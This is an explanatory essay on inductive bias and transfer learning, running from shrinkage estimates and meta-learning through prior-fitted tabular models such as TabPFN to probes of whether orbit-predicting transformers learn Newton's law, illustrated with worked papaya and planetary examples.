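A researcher who knows no equation or symmetry may still have data from similar problems. Suppose the newcomer to the island wants to know the average sugar content of the papayas on one tree, in grams per 100 grams of fruit. Four papayas from the tree average 12. Papayas on the same tree vary with a standard deviation of 2, so the average of four papayas has a variance of 2²/4 = 1. The newcomer also knows that the true averages of the other trees have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25.

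If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each number by one over its variance:

(12/1 + 10/0.25) / (1/1 + 1/0.25) = 52/5 = 10.4

The variance of this estimate is 1/5 = 0.2. Without the other trees, the newcomer would need 20 papayas from this tree to get the same variance, since 2²/20 = 0.2. Statisticians call the method shrinkage because it pulls the raw average towards the centre of the related values.

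The gain depends on the tree being like the others. The combined estimate gives the raw average a weight of 0.2 and the number 10 a weight of 0.8. If the tree's true average is a distance d from 10, the expected squared error is 0.8²d² + 0.2² × 1, or 0.64d² + 0.04. The raw average's expected squared error is 1 for any d, so combining helps only if d is less than √1.5, or about 1.2.

| True average of the tree | Expected squared error, raw average | Expected squared error, combined estimate |
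|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 10.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.60 |
| 13 | 1 | 5.80 |

Only about one in 70 trees like the others is more than 1.2 from the centre, but a tree of a different variety could easily be that far away. Measuring more fruit would limit the error, because the weight on the other trees falls to about 4 percent once the newcomer has measured 400 papayas from this tree.

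In practice the newcomer also has to estimate the 10 and the 0.5. Suppose the newcomer uses four papayas from each tree. The tree averages then have a variance of 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from differences between trees and 1 from differences between papayas on the same tree. Subtracting the 1 from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance between trees, but with 20 trees the standard error of that estimate is about 0.4, which is larger than the 0.25 itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 300 trees.

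### Learning which hypothesis class to use

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) extends the idea from single numbers to hypothesis classes. Each learning problem is a task, and an environment is a probability distribution over tasks. The learner receives a family of hypothesis classes and has to find the one that suits the environment. It sees T tasks from the environment, with m examples of each. For each class, it finds the function that best fits each task's examples and averages the T training errors. It then keeps the class with the lowest average and uses it for new tasks.

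For example, suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no measurements of each papaya. Taste depends on only three of them, the same three for every variety, but each variety has its own rule. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three measurements, and each choice allows 2^8 = 256 rules. The earlier bound for finite classes shows that 275 examples are enough to learn one variety's rule to within 10 percent error, with 95 percent probability. If the newcomer already knew which three measurements mattered, 86 would be enough.

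Learning several varieties together spreads the cost of finding the three measurements. If a set of T rules has an average error above ε, it fits all mT examples with probability at most e^(−εmT), so it is enough to have

m ≥ [ln(166,167,000) + T ln(256) + ln(1/δ)] / (εT)

| Varieties learned together | Examples of each that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 275 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 100 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 56 |

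These figures can fall below 86 because they limit only the average error over the varieties, not the error on each one.

Baxter proves a bound of the same shape for neural networks in which all tasks share the layers that compute k features, and each task has its own output weights. If the shared layers have W weights, the number of examples needed per task is at most of the order of

(1/ε²) [(k + 1 + W/T) ln(1/ε) + (1/T) ln(1/δ)]

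For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows as k + W/T, where k is the number of features, W is the number of shared weights and T is the number of tasks. With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, k + W/T is 10,010 for one task, 110 for 100 tasks and 11 for 10,000 tasks.

That is enough to do well on the T training tasks. For the features to suit new tasks, the bound also requires T to be at least on the order of W ln(1/ε)/ε². W/T is then far below 1, so the learner needs about k examples of each task but more tasks than the shared layers have weights. Meeting these bounds is sufficient in any environment, but an easy one may need far fewer tasks.

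The guarantee also requires that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks, and that the family include a class that suits most of them. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias". The learner gains nothing from a family whose only member is the class of all functions, and it cannot succeed without a suitable class in the family, however many tasks it sees. But choosing a family is often easier than choosing a class. The newcomer only has to believe that some three measurements determine taste, and can then learn from the tasks which three.

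A suitable class may still fail on particular tasks, because the guarantee applies only to the average over the environment. If the best function in the class for each task has an error of 2 percent on average across tasks, the best error could still be 10 percent on as many as one task in five.

In an early experiment, Baxter and Bartlett used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of how similar two images are. They then used that measure, unchanged, to learn 2,600 other characters.

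### Two papayas per person

A learner can find a good representation from tasks that each have too few examples to be learned on their own. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues prove this in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) for representations that turn d measurements into k weighted sums.

In the simplest case, k is 1. Suppose everyone on the island scores papayas by the same weighted sum of measurements, but each person has their own threshold for "tasty". Each person tastes two papayas. If someone likes one and dislikes the other, the first must have the higher score. We learn very little about that person's threshold from this, but we can rule out every set of weights that ranks the two papayas the other way. With enough people, these comparisons determine the weights closely. The number of people needed grows in proportion to d.

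For larger k, each person's rule is a flat boundary in a space of k dimensions. A flat boundary can separate any k + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled, so k + 1 examples per task cannot rule out a representation. With k + 2 examples, there are representations in which no flat boundary fits a person's verdicts. The method picks the representation for which this happens least often. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that k + 2 examples per task is the exact minimum if some representation fits every task perfectly.

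With so few examples per task, however, their bound on the number of tasks grows exponentially with k. Even once the representation is known, a new person still has to taste on the order of k/ε² papayas before the learner can find that person's boundary.

### Shared layers and starting weights

One way to apply these ideas to neural networks is multi-task learning, which Rich Caruana described in 1997. A single network trains on several tasks at once, with shared layers and a separate output for each task. Errors on every task change the shared layers, so training strengthens features that help with several tasks more than features that help with only one.

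Pretraining followed by fine-tuning does the same thing in two stages. After pretraining, the researcher often replaces the network's last layer, then fine-tunes the network on the small set of examples for the new task. If the fine-tuning is short, the weights stay close to their pretrained values, much as the estimate for the papaya tree stayed close to 10.

The starting weights matter because many sets of weights fit a small training set. In the earlier example with two unknown weights, gradient descent led to a prediction of 2 when it started at (0, 0) and 6 when it started at (0, 2). If the weights for similar tasks cluster around (0, 2), then 6 is the better prediction.

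*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes model-agnostic meta-learning, a 2017 technique that searches for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks well. Ordinary pretraining does not do this directly. For each training task, the program takes a few steps of gradient descent from the current starting weights, using some of the task's examples, and measures the error on the others. It then changes the starting weights to reduce this error, averaged over the tasks. A network with the resulting weights may do poorly on every task at first, but it improves quickly with a few examples.

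Researchers can also invent the tasks, which lets them give a network an assumption they can express as a probability distribution. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes three steps: define a Bayesian prior over tasks, sample many tasks from it, and have the network meta-learn from the samples. In that work, each task is a language, so the network acquires a prior over languages.

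### Networks trained on synthetic tables

A prior-fitted network takes this approach further, because it learns a new task without changing its weights at all. The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as spreadsheets of patients or chemical compounds. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how it works:

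1. A program draws a random network of causes and effects. Each quantity in it is a random function of its causes plus noise, and the functions include small neural networks and decision trees.
2. The program picks some of the quantities as the columns of a table and another as the output to predict, then generates the rows.
3. It hides the output in some of the rows, and the neural network learns to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table. Training covers about 100 million such tables.
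4. A user gives the trained network a real table in which some rows have known outputs. The network reads the whole table and predicts the missing outputs in one pass.

Each table here has its own random law, unlike the doctor's simulated patients in the drug example, who all followed one known law. During training, the network minimises the average of −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct hidden output y for the input x, and D is the set of rows with known outputs. This average is smallest when q equals the Bayesian prediction for the prior from which the program draws its tables.

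For example, suppose the program generates millions of papaya trees whose averages centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and draws five papayas from each tree with a standard deviation of 2. The network is trained to predict the fifth papaya from the other four. If four papayas average 12, a well-trained network will predict a value near 10.4, although nobody gave it the formula. It will make the same prediction for a real tree of another variety, for which 10.4 may be a poor guess.

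*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI on a recent group of such models, states that a prior-fitted network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior. The report also describes how the priors differ. TabICL, a rival of TabPFN, adds functions made of decision trees, which change in sudden steps. TabDPT trains on real tables, which may contain patterns that a synthetic prior lacks, but there are fewer real tables, and they must not overlap with the test tables. The Seldon developers use only synthetic tables and discard those whose output can't be predicted from the other columns, so their models never train on tables where the right conclusion is that the other columns are useless for prediction.

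A researcher can give a model more specific experience by fine-tuning it. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN further on a set of sine curves and tested it on another set, shifted relative to the first. The extra training helped even when the shift was large, and helped more when the two sets were more alike.

### Results on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On the classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed the strongest conventional methods even when those had been tuned for four hours. With half of the training rows, it matched the performance of CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, trained on all of them. The comparison gave the best method on each dataset a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, however close their results were, which can make small differences look large.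 On this scale, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752 at their default settings.

Outside researchers found no such lead on medical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version, TabPFN-2.5, with twelve conventional methods on twelve tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive five years. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. TabPFN beat the best conventional method on two tasks and lost on ten, but most of the differences were within two percentage points. It also took about five times as long.

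The comparison put TabPFN at a disadvantage by matching it on each task against whichever of the twelve methods had scored highest. Some of the tables were also very large, with up to 139,528 patients, and Shaktah and colleagues acknowledge that TabPFN could not make full use of them. But the 21 earlier clinical studies they cite are no more decisive, since seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured conventional methods and seven had mixed results.

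*Beyond IID* (2026), a larger comparison, helps explain the disagreement. It tested three pretrained table models and eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. The pretrained models were clearly better on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20 percent. They did best on small tables and on tables where the test rows were a random sample of the whole. Only two dataset properties had a statistically significant link to poor results for them: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from groups absent from the training set, such as a new hospital or country. Some of the researchers also develop the pretrained models, though one of them also helped develop a leading conventional method.

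The shrinkage example suggests why a pretrained model's advantage should fade on large tables, where the data outweigh any prior, but not why the model should fall behind. One possible reason is that training on large tables takes a lot of computation, so several developers begin with small ones. The problem with new groups is more like that of the unfamiliar papaya variety. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the researchers removed the column that identifies the group, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when they left the data unchanged.

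Developers have since changed their priors in response. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's makers, describes a synthetic prior tuned towards grouped data, tables with many columns and columns with many categories. The new model ranked first overall on a reduced version of the same benchmark. Tuned conventional neural networks still did better on grouped and very large data, but the new model matched them on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows. Its makers also doubled the network's width, changed how it encodes numbers and gave it the group column as input, so the improvement may not come mainly from the prior.

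By November 2026, pretrained models led TabArena, a public ranking based on 51 datasets, ahead of tuned decision-tree methods. *Seldon TFM family* reports that the larger of its two open models ranked fourth among 109 entries. Neuralk-AI also wrote ten kinds of artificial test to expose weaknesses in such models. In one, the output depended on whether the number of "yes" values among eight yes-or-no features was odd. Only three models solved it, two of them the open Seldon models. A model can therefore rank high on ordinary tables and still fail to learn a simple rule that its prior makes unlikely.

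### When other tasks do harm

Negative transfer occurs when data from other tasks make predictions worse than the target task's own data alone would. This happened in the papaya example, where the combined estimate was worse than the raw average for any tree more than 1.2 from the centre.

To predict whether transfer will help, a researcher needs a measure of similarity between tasks. Many older measures are symmetric, like a distance. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, use one that depends on direction. Let E_P(h) be the excess error of a function h on the source task P, meaning its error minus that of the best function in the class, and let E_D(h) be the same for the target task D. The source has transfer exponent ρ to the target if, for some constant C and every h in the class,

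E_D(h) ≤ C · E_P(h)^(1/ρ)

If the exponent ρ is small, a function that does well on the source task must also do well on the target task. When the two tasks have the same best function, n source examples are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples. With ρ = 2, for example, 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 target examples.

Suppose papayas are tasty if they are softer than some cutoff, which is the same in two markets. The first market sells many papayas close to the cutoff, so misplacing it by a small distance t gives a wrong answer for a share t of the fruit. The second sells mostly very hard or very soft papayas, so the same mistake affects only a share t². The transfer exponent is 2 from the second market to the first but 1/2 from the first to the second, a difference that a symmetric distance between the markets would not show. For someone who shops only in the second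 market, 100 papayas from the first are therefore about as useful as 10,000 from the second.

The data alone may not show which tasks to trust. Suppose 16,010 people have each tasted five papayas of one kind and said whether each was tasty. Ten of them always judge correctly, and the rest do hardly better than guessing. By chance, about 500 of the unreliable people will call all five papayas tasty, and about 500 will call none of them tasty. These two numbers typically differ by about 30, so ten experts on one side would go unnoticed. Counting all the verdicts does not help, because the experts add only about 25 more correct verdicts than guessing would, while the total varies by about 140 by chance. Someone who knew which people were the experts could tell whether the papayas were tasty from a single expert's answer.

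Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, even if all tasks share the same best function, there are noisy settings in which no method given only the samples can guarantee that error falls faster than it would with the target's own data alone. A method that is also given the ranking of tasks by closeness to the target can do much better. This ranking may be available when, for example, conditions drift slowly, since recent data are then probably the most relevant. The impossibility result also depends on the unhelpful tasks being a large enough majority. If at most a fixed fraction of tasks are far from the target, a method can use the rest without information about which they are.

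If everyone in the example had tasted 50 papayas, the experts would have stood out, because a coin almost never gives the same result 50 times. But Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that more examples per task do not remove the difficulty in general. In their construction, the better sources are only less noisy than the others, not perfect. However large each sample is, enough tasks can hide which sources are better. The number of tasks needed to hide them grows exponentially with the number of examples per task, so doubling the examples squares the number of tasks. The result leaves open whether a few dozen tasks with thousands of examples each would be enough to identify the better sources.

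A researcher can also check whether the target's own data fit what the other tasks suggest, but this check is weakest when data are scarce, which is when the other tasks help most. In the papaya example, the newcomer could reject the other trees as a guide if the new tree's average was too far from 10 to be likely for a tree of the same kind. With four papayas and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, this test would detect a tree with a true average of 12 only 42 percent of the time. With 20 papayas it would detect the tree 94 percent of the time, but the average of those 20 alone would be as precise as an estimate that combined four papayas with the data from the other trees.

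### Past problems and the next one

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies to transfer between tasks, where the assumption comes from data. Suppose a learner faces N problems in turn, each with a target function from n inputs to k outputs, and learns the first m targets completely. The next problem has kⁿ possible targets. Each appears in the same number of target sequences that agree with everything learned so far, namely k^((N−m−1)n).

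The proof reuses the earlier counting argument. If we number every possible target, the sequence of problems becomes a single function from a problem's position to its target's number. The m known targets are then m training examples for that function, and they do not determine its next value. Even if the first thousand targets modulo 19 were all the line f(x) = x, as many of the remaining sequences would continue with the cubic as with the line. The same holds for a learner whose inductive bias comes from evolution, because the problems its ancestors faced are also past problems.

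Baxter's model avoids this result by assuming that past and future tasks come from one environment, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to tasks instead of examples. This assumption is not enough by itself, because if the environment produced all functions equally often, no restricted class would suit most of its tasks.

We can test the assumption that an environment has useful structure by holding out whole tasks instead of single examples. The newcomer can set some trees aside, estimate the centre and spread from the others, and see whether shrinkage improves the estimates for the held-out trees. Benchmarks test pretrained table models in this way, with each dataset as a held-out task. The result depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, as the difference between the general and clinical results suggests, and data from a hospital with an unusual patient population may resemble none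 of them.

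## How can one find out which assumptions a trained model has adopted?

A network can pick up assumptions from its design, its training procedure or other tasks without anyone writing them down, so researchers have to infer them from its behavior. A held-out test helps little, because models with different assumptions can get similar scores on data that resemble the training set.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a planet moving in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1. In suitable units, the pull towards the centre at distance r is 1/r² under Newton's law and r under a spring-like law. Both pulls equal 1 on this circle, so both laws predict the same position at every moment, and a model built on either passes any held-out test on this orbit. At a distance of 2, however, the pull is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the spring-like law.

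Similarly, trained networks can differ internally even when they predict equally well. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Both kinds predicted a walker's steps on a grid as well as possible, but only the transformers computed the walker's situation in a separate stage. Stress tests across random seeds can expose differences between models, but they do not identify the assumption behind each one.

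### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a pretrained model against a theory that the researcher proposes. The theory consists of a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. A function obeys the theory if its output depends only on the state. The test, called an inductive bias probe, looks at how the model generalises from a few examples:

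1. Give each state a random output, such as 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on a small set of inputs with these outputs.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random outputs. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the datasets.

The probe does not measure accuracy, because the theory may allow several ways to extend the same few examples. It checks whether the model respects the theory's states, by treating inputs in the same state alike, and whether it distinguishes them, by treating inputs in different states differently. If m is the model after fine-tuning, the two measures are

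R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in the same state)

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in different states)

One test case is an object that moves along a line. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that Vafa compares it to a frog that hops between lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". If the frog starts on pad 1, it ends there after "right, left" or "stay, stay", and on pad 2 after "right, stay" or "stay, right". The theory is that only the final pad matters.

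We now fine-tune two models on "right, left" and "stay, right", one input for each pad. One model's predictions depend on the final pad, and the other's depend on the first call. The table lists their predictions for the four inputs in the order "right, left", "stay, stay", "right, stay", "stay, right".

| Random outputs for pads 1 and 2 | Model that goes by the pad | Model that goes by the first call |
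|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both models fit both training examples in every row. The model that predicts from the pad always gives the same prediction for inputs that end on the same pad, so R = 1. For inputs that end on different pads, the random outputs match half the time, so D = 1/2. The model that predicts from the first call has R = 1/2 and D = 1/4. A model that gave all four inputs the same output would have R = 1 but D = 0, so the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that a perfect model scores 1 on each.

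On a line with five positions, every network tested always predicted a legal next move, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting the states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

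The Othello networks seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer was better at distinguishing boards with different legal moves (0.63) than different boards with the same legal moves (0.46). A network needs only this grouping to predict legal moves.

A model with higher scores does not always learn related tasks better. An untrained transformer scored higher on the Othello probe than the pretrained one, with 0.71 and 0.84 on the two measures, but the pretrained one was much better at learning new Othello tasks. For example, it judged which player had more pieces with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the untrained one. The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. As that number rose from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's score for respecting states fell from 0.86 to 0.58, and its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.36 to 0.85.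 The researcher also has to propose a theory before using the probe, and a low score is evidence against that theory but does not show what the model assumes instead.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them well. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from laws of force and motion that also apply to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would adopt anything like Newton's laws.

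They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 positions. With two coordinates per position, this gave 20 billion tokens, the separate items in a transformer's input. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On held-out systems, its R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

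For the probe, the state consisted of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because the outputs were now continuous, the researchers measured the distance between the network's predictions for two inputs across the 100 datasets. They compared this with the distance between the predictions of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The two distances matched poorly. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

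They then tested force directly. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of the true force vectors for planets in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

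where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that used the most similar known states.

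The network therefore had no accurate rule for force that it could apply across systems. Vafa and colleagues add that it behaved as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker, because a search for short formulas can return a different, strange formula each time it runs on poor predictions. The failure itself was fairly robust, since the probe gave much the same result for systems with only two bodies of similar mass, even when the network had seen two correct outputs from each orbit it was tested on.

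### Three missing assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to assumptions that the transformer lacked, including the assumption that nearby positions are similar. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own 768 adjustable numbers, initially random, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Training only partly corrected this. The best weighted sum of a bin's numbers recovered its true position with an R² of 0.86, and on such a map a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute the distance on which the force depends.

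More data helped, but the amount needed grew quickly with the number of bins. In small networks trained on simple waves, the error in this map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V bins and D training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues instead gave the network each position as continuous coordinates. Vafa's team had tried this and found that it worked worse than bins. Small errors grow over a long forecast because the network takes its own predictions as inputs. In some forecasts the planet fell into the star or flew off into space. Bins limit such errors by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

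The solution was to train with a noisy context. The researchers added random noise to the past positions but kept the next position exact, which taught the network to correct small errors in its inputs:

Σ |r(i+1) − f(r(i) + σε(i), r(i−1) + σε(i−1), …)|²

Here r(i) is the position at step i, ε(i) is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. A moderate σ of 0.1 worked best for orbits with semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates performed better than bins at every training set size. Without the noise, they could still perform worse than bins when the training set was large.

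These changes improved the forecasts but did not lead to Newton's law. For that, the network also needed a short memory. Over a short time step h, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + h²a(t)

where a(t) is the acceleration caused by the star's pull at the current position. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, if the network can calculate the pull. Liu and colleagues trained networks with memories of different lengths. They then looked for weighted sums of each network's internal values that matched either the force or the shape of the orbit, a method called linear probing. The table gives the R² of the best match.

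| Positions in memory | Force (Newton) | Size and shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long memory, the network represented the ellipse almost exactly, as if it were fitting a curve to the whole path and continuing it. With a short memory, it represented the force instead. At intermediate lengths, the representation changed gradually from one to the other.

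### How much of this is discovery?

The researchers did not give the short-memory network a formula for force, but they chose a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. If they had chosen by forecast accuracy, they would have used a longer memory, since networks with longer memories predicted orbits better. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network, a limitation they acknowledge. The study shows which assumptions are enough for a transformer to represent a known law, but it did not discover an unknown one.

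The short memory also depends on the star's mass always being the same in the simplified data. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity, but not how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls on it. In Vafa's simulations the star's mass varied tenfold, so a network with a memory of two positions could not have determined the next one. A linear probe shows only that the force can be read off from the network's internal values. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so they did not test whether the network would rely on force when it learned a new task.

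Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to that test. They kept the bins but gave positions relative to the star, and also trained the network to predict how its internal representation of a planet changes as the planet moves. They then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. The average cosine between the predicted and true force directions was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for a plain network and 1 for perfect predictions. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, so the assumptions helped but did not produce a good force law. The result comes from one pretraining run and the best of nine designs.

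*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a closer match to a known law. A network trained on simulated orbits had internal frequencies that followed Kepler's third law, under which a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to a^(−3/2), where a is the orbit's semi-major axis. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. Here too, the researchers chose the relation to test.

### Estimating a hidden penalty

Sometimes a training procedure acts as if its loss included a penalty that nobody added. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate this penalty from the slope of the loss where training ends. If the slope is not zero, they look for a penalty whose own slope would cancel it.

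Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss (w − 2)², and the researcher stops training early, at w = 1.6. The slope of the loss at that point is 2(1.6 − 2) = −0.8. A penalty λw² has slope 3.2λ there, so λ = 0.25 cancels it. Minimising (w − 2)² + 0.25w² gives w = 1.6, so stopping early had the same effect as this penalty.

With one weight, some value of λ nearly always fits, so the method is a real test only when the same λ has to fit the slopes of thousands of weights. Rudoler and colleagues used it to recover penalties they had added themselves, and also the penalty on squared weights that theory predicts for early stopping. But the researcher still has to propose the form of the penalty, and two similar penalties can be hard to tell apart. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers have no precise way to compare the inductive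 biases of two network designs except by experiment.

### Marginal likelihood

A researcher who has several candidate assumptions can compare the probabilities they gave to the data in advance. This probability is called the marginal likelihood. If assumption A gives each function f the prior probability P(f | A), the marginal likelihood of the data D is

P(D | A) = Σ P(f | A) P(D | f)

In the modulo-19 example, one of the 361 lines fits the three observations, so the data have a probability of 1/361 if all lines are equally likely. Of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, 19 fit, so the data have a probability of 1/6,859 if all these polynomials are equally likely. The data therefore favour the assumption of a line by 19 to 1. The larger class does worse because its probability is spread over more possible outcomes.

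This comparison is fair only if the researcher fixed the candidates before seeing the data, because the tailor-made class x³ − 4x² + ax + b ties with the lines at 1/361.

The result can also depend on details of the prior that hardly affect predictions. Suppose one newcomer to the island assumes that a tree's average sugar content is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 grams, and another assumes anywhere from 0 to 100. After four papayas that average 12 grams, they make almost identical predictions, but the wider assumption has a marginal likelihood only a fifth as large.

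For a neural network, the sum runs over all possible settings of the weights, so researchers can only approximate it. Assumptions that gave the same probability to every observation remain tied. For example, Newton's law and the spring-like law tie on the circular orbit however many positions an astronomer records.

### Measuring where the candidates disagree

To break such a tie, the researcher needs to take a measurement where the candidates' predictions differ. For example, the line and two curves through the points at 0, 1 and 2 differ by at most 0.75 at x = 0.5 but by up to 48 at x = 4, so x = 4 is a much better choice if measurements are noisy.

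Yuan and Liu calculate this for the two laws of attraction. An experimenter releases an object from rest at a distance of 2, instead of watching the circular orbit, and measures its distance from the centre at time 0.4. An object that starts from rest moves about ½at² in a short time t. Under Newton's law, the distance moved is ½ × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.02, and under the spring-like law it is ½ × 2 × 0.16 = 0.16. The predictions differ by about 0.14, or 0.138 in an exact calculation.

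Suppose each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The experimenter averages n readings from separate releases and chooses the law whose prediction is closer. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, and for a 1 percent chance of error, half the gap between the predictions must be 2.33 times as large as that. This gives

n ≥ (0.465/gap)²

For a gap of 0.138, the result is 11.4, so 12 releases are enough. The table compares this design with others.

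| Start | Time of reading | Gap between predictions | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular orbit at distance 1 | any | 0 | no number is enough |
| At rest, distance 1 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| At rest, distance 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| At rest, distance 2 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| At rest, distance 2 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| At rest, distance 2 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

A new experiment can also fail, by chance, to distinguish the two laws. If the object starts at rest from a distance of about 1.03, both laws predict the same reading at time 0.6, even though they predict different motion before then. Even a well-designed experiment separates only the candidate laws on the list. Yuan and Liu point out that other laws might agree with the true one on both the circular orbit and the release, and that ruling them out would take further experiments.

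*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tested this strategy on 12 simulated physics problems with altered laws. A language model proposed formulas, and a program chose measurements where the formulas disagreed most. On the medium-difficulty problems, when GPT-4.1-mini could run its own code, this approach and a variant that chose measurements at random used an average of 8.6 measurements per problem, compared with 22.5 when the model planned its own measurements.

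It is unclear whether choosing by disagreement produced the saving, because the program could also request at most four measurements at a time, while the model working alone had no such limit. Random choice led to the correct law in 9 of 24 attempts, compared with 10 for each of two disagreement rules, though its formulas had larger numerical errors on average. With the larger GPT-4.1, random choice led to 11 correct laws and each disagreement rule to 10. Random choice may have done so well because the simulators had no measurement noise, so almost any input would separate two different formulas. With noise, a poor choice can require many more trials, as in the orbit example, where it took 679 instead of 3.
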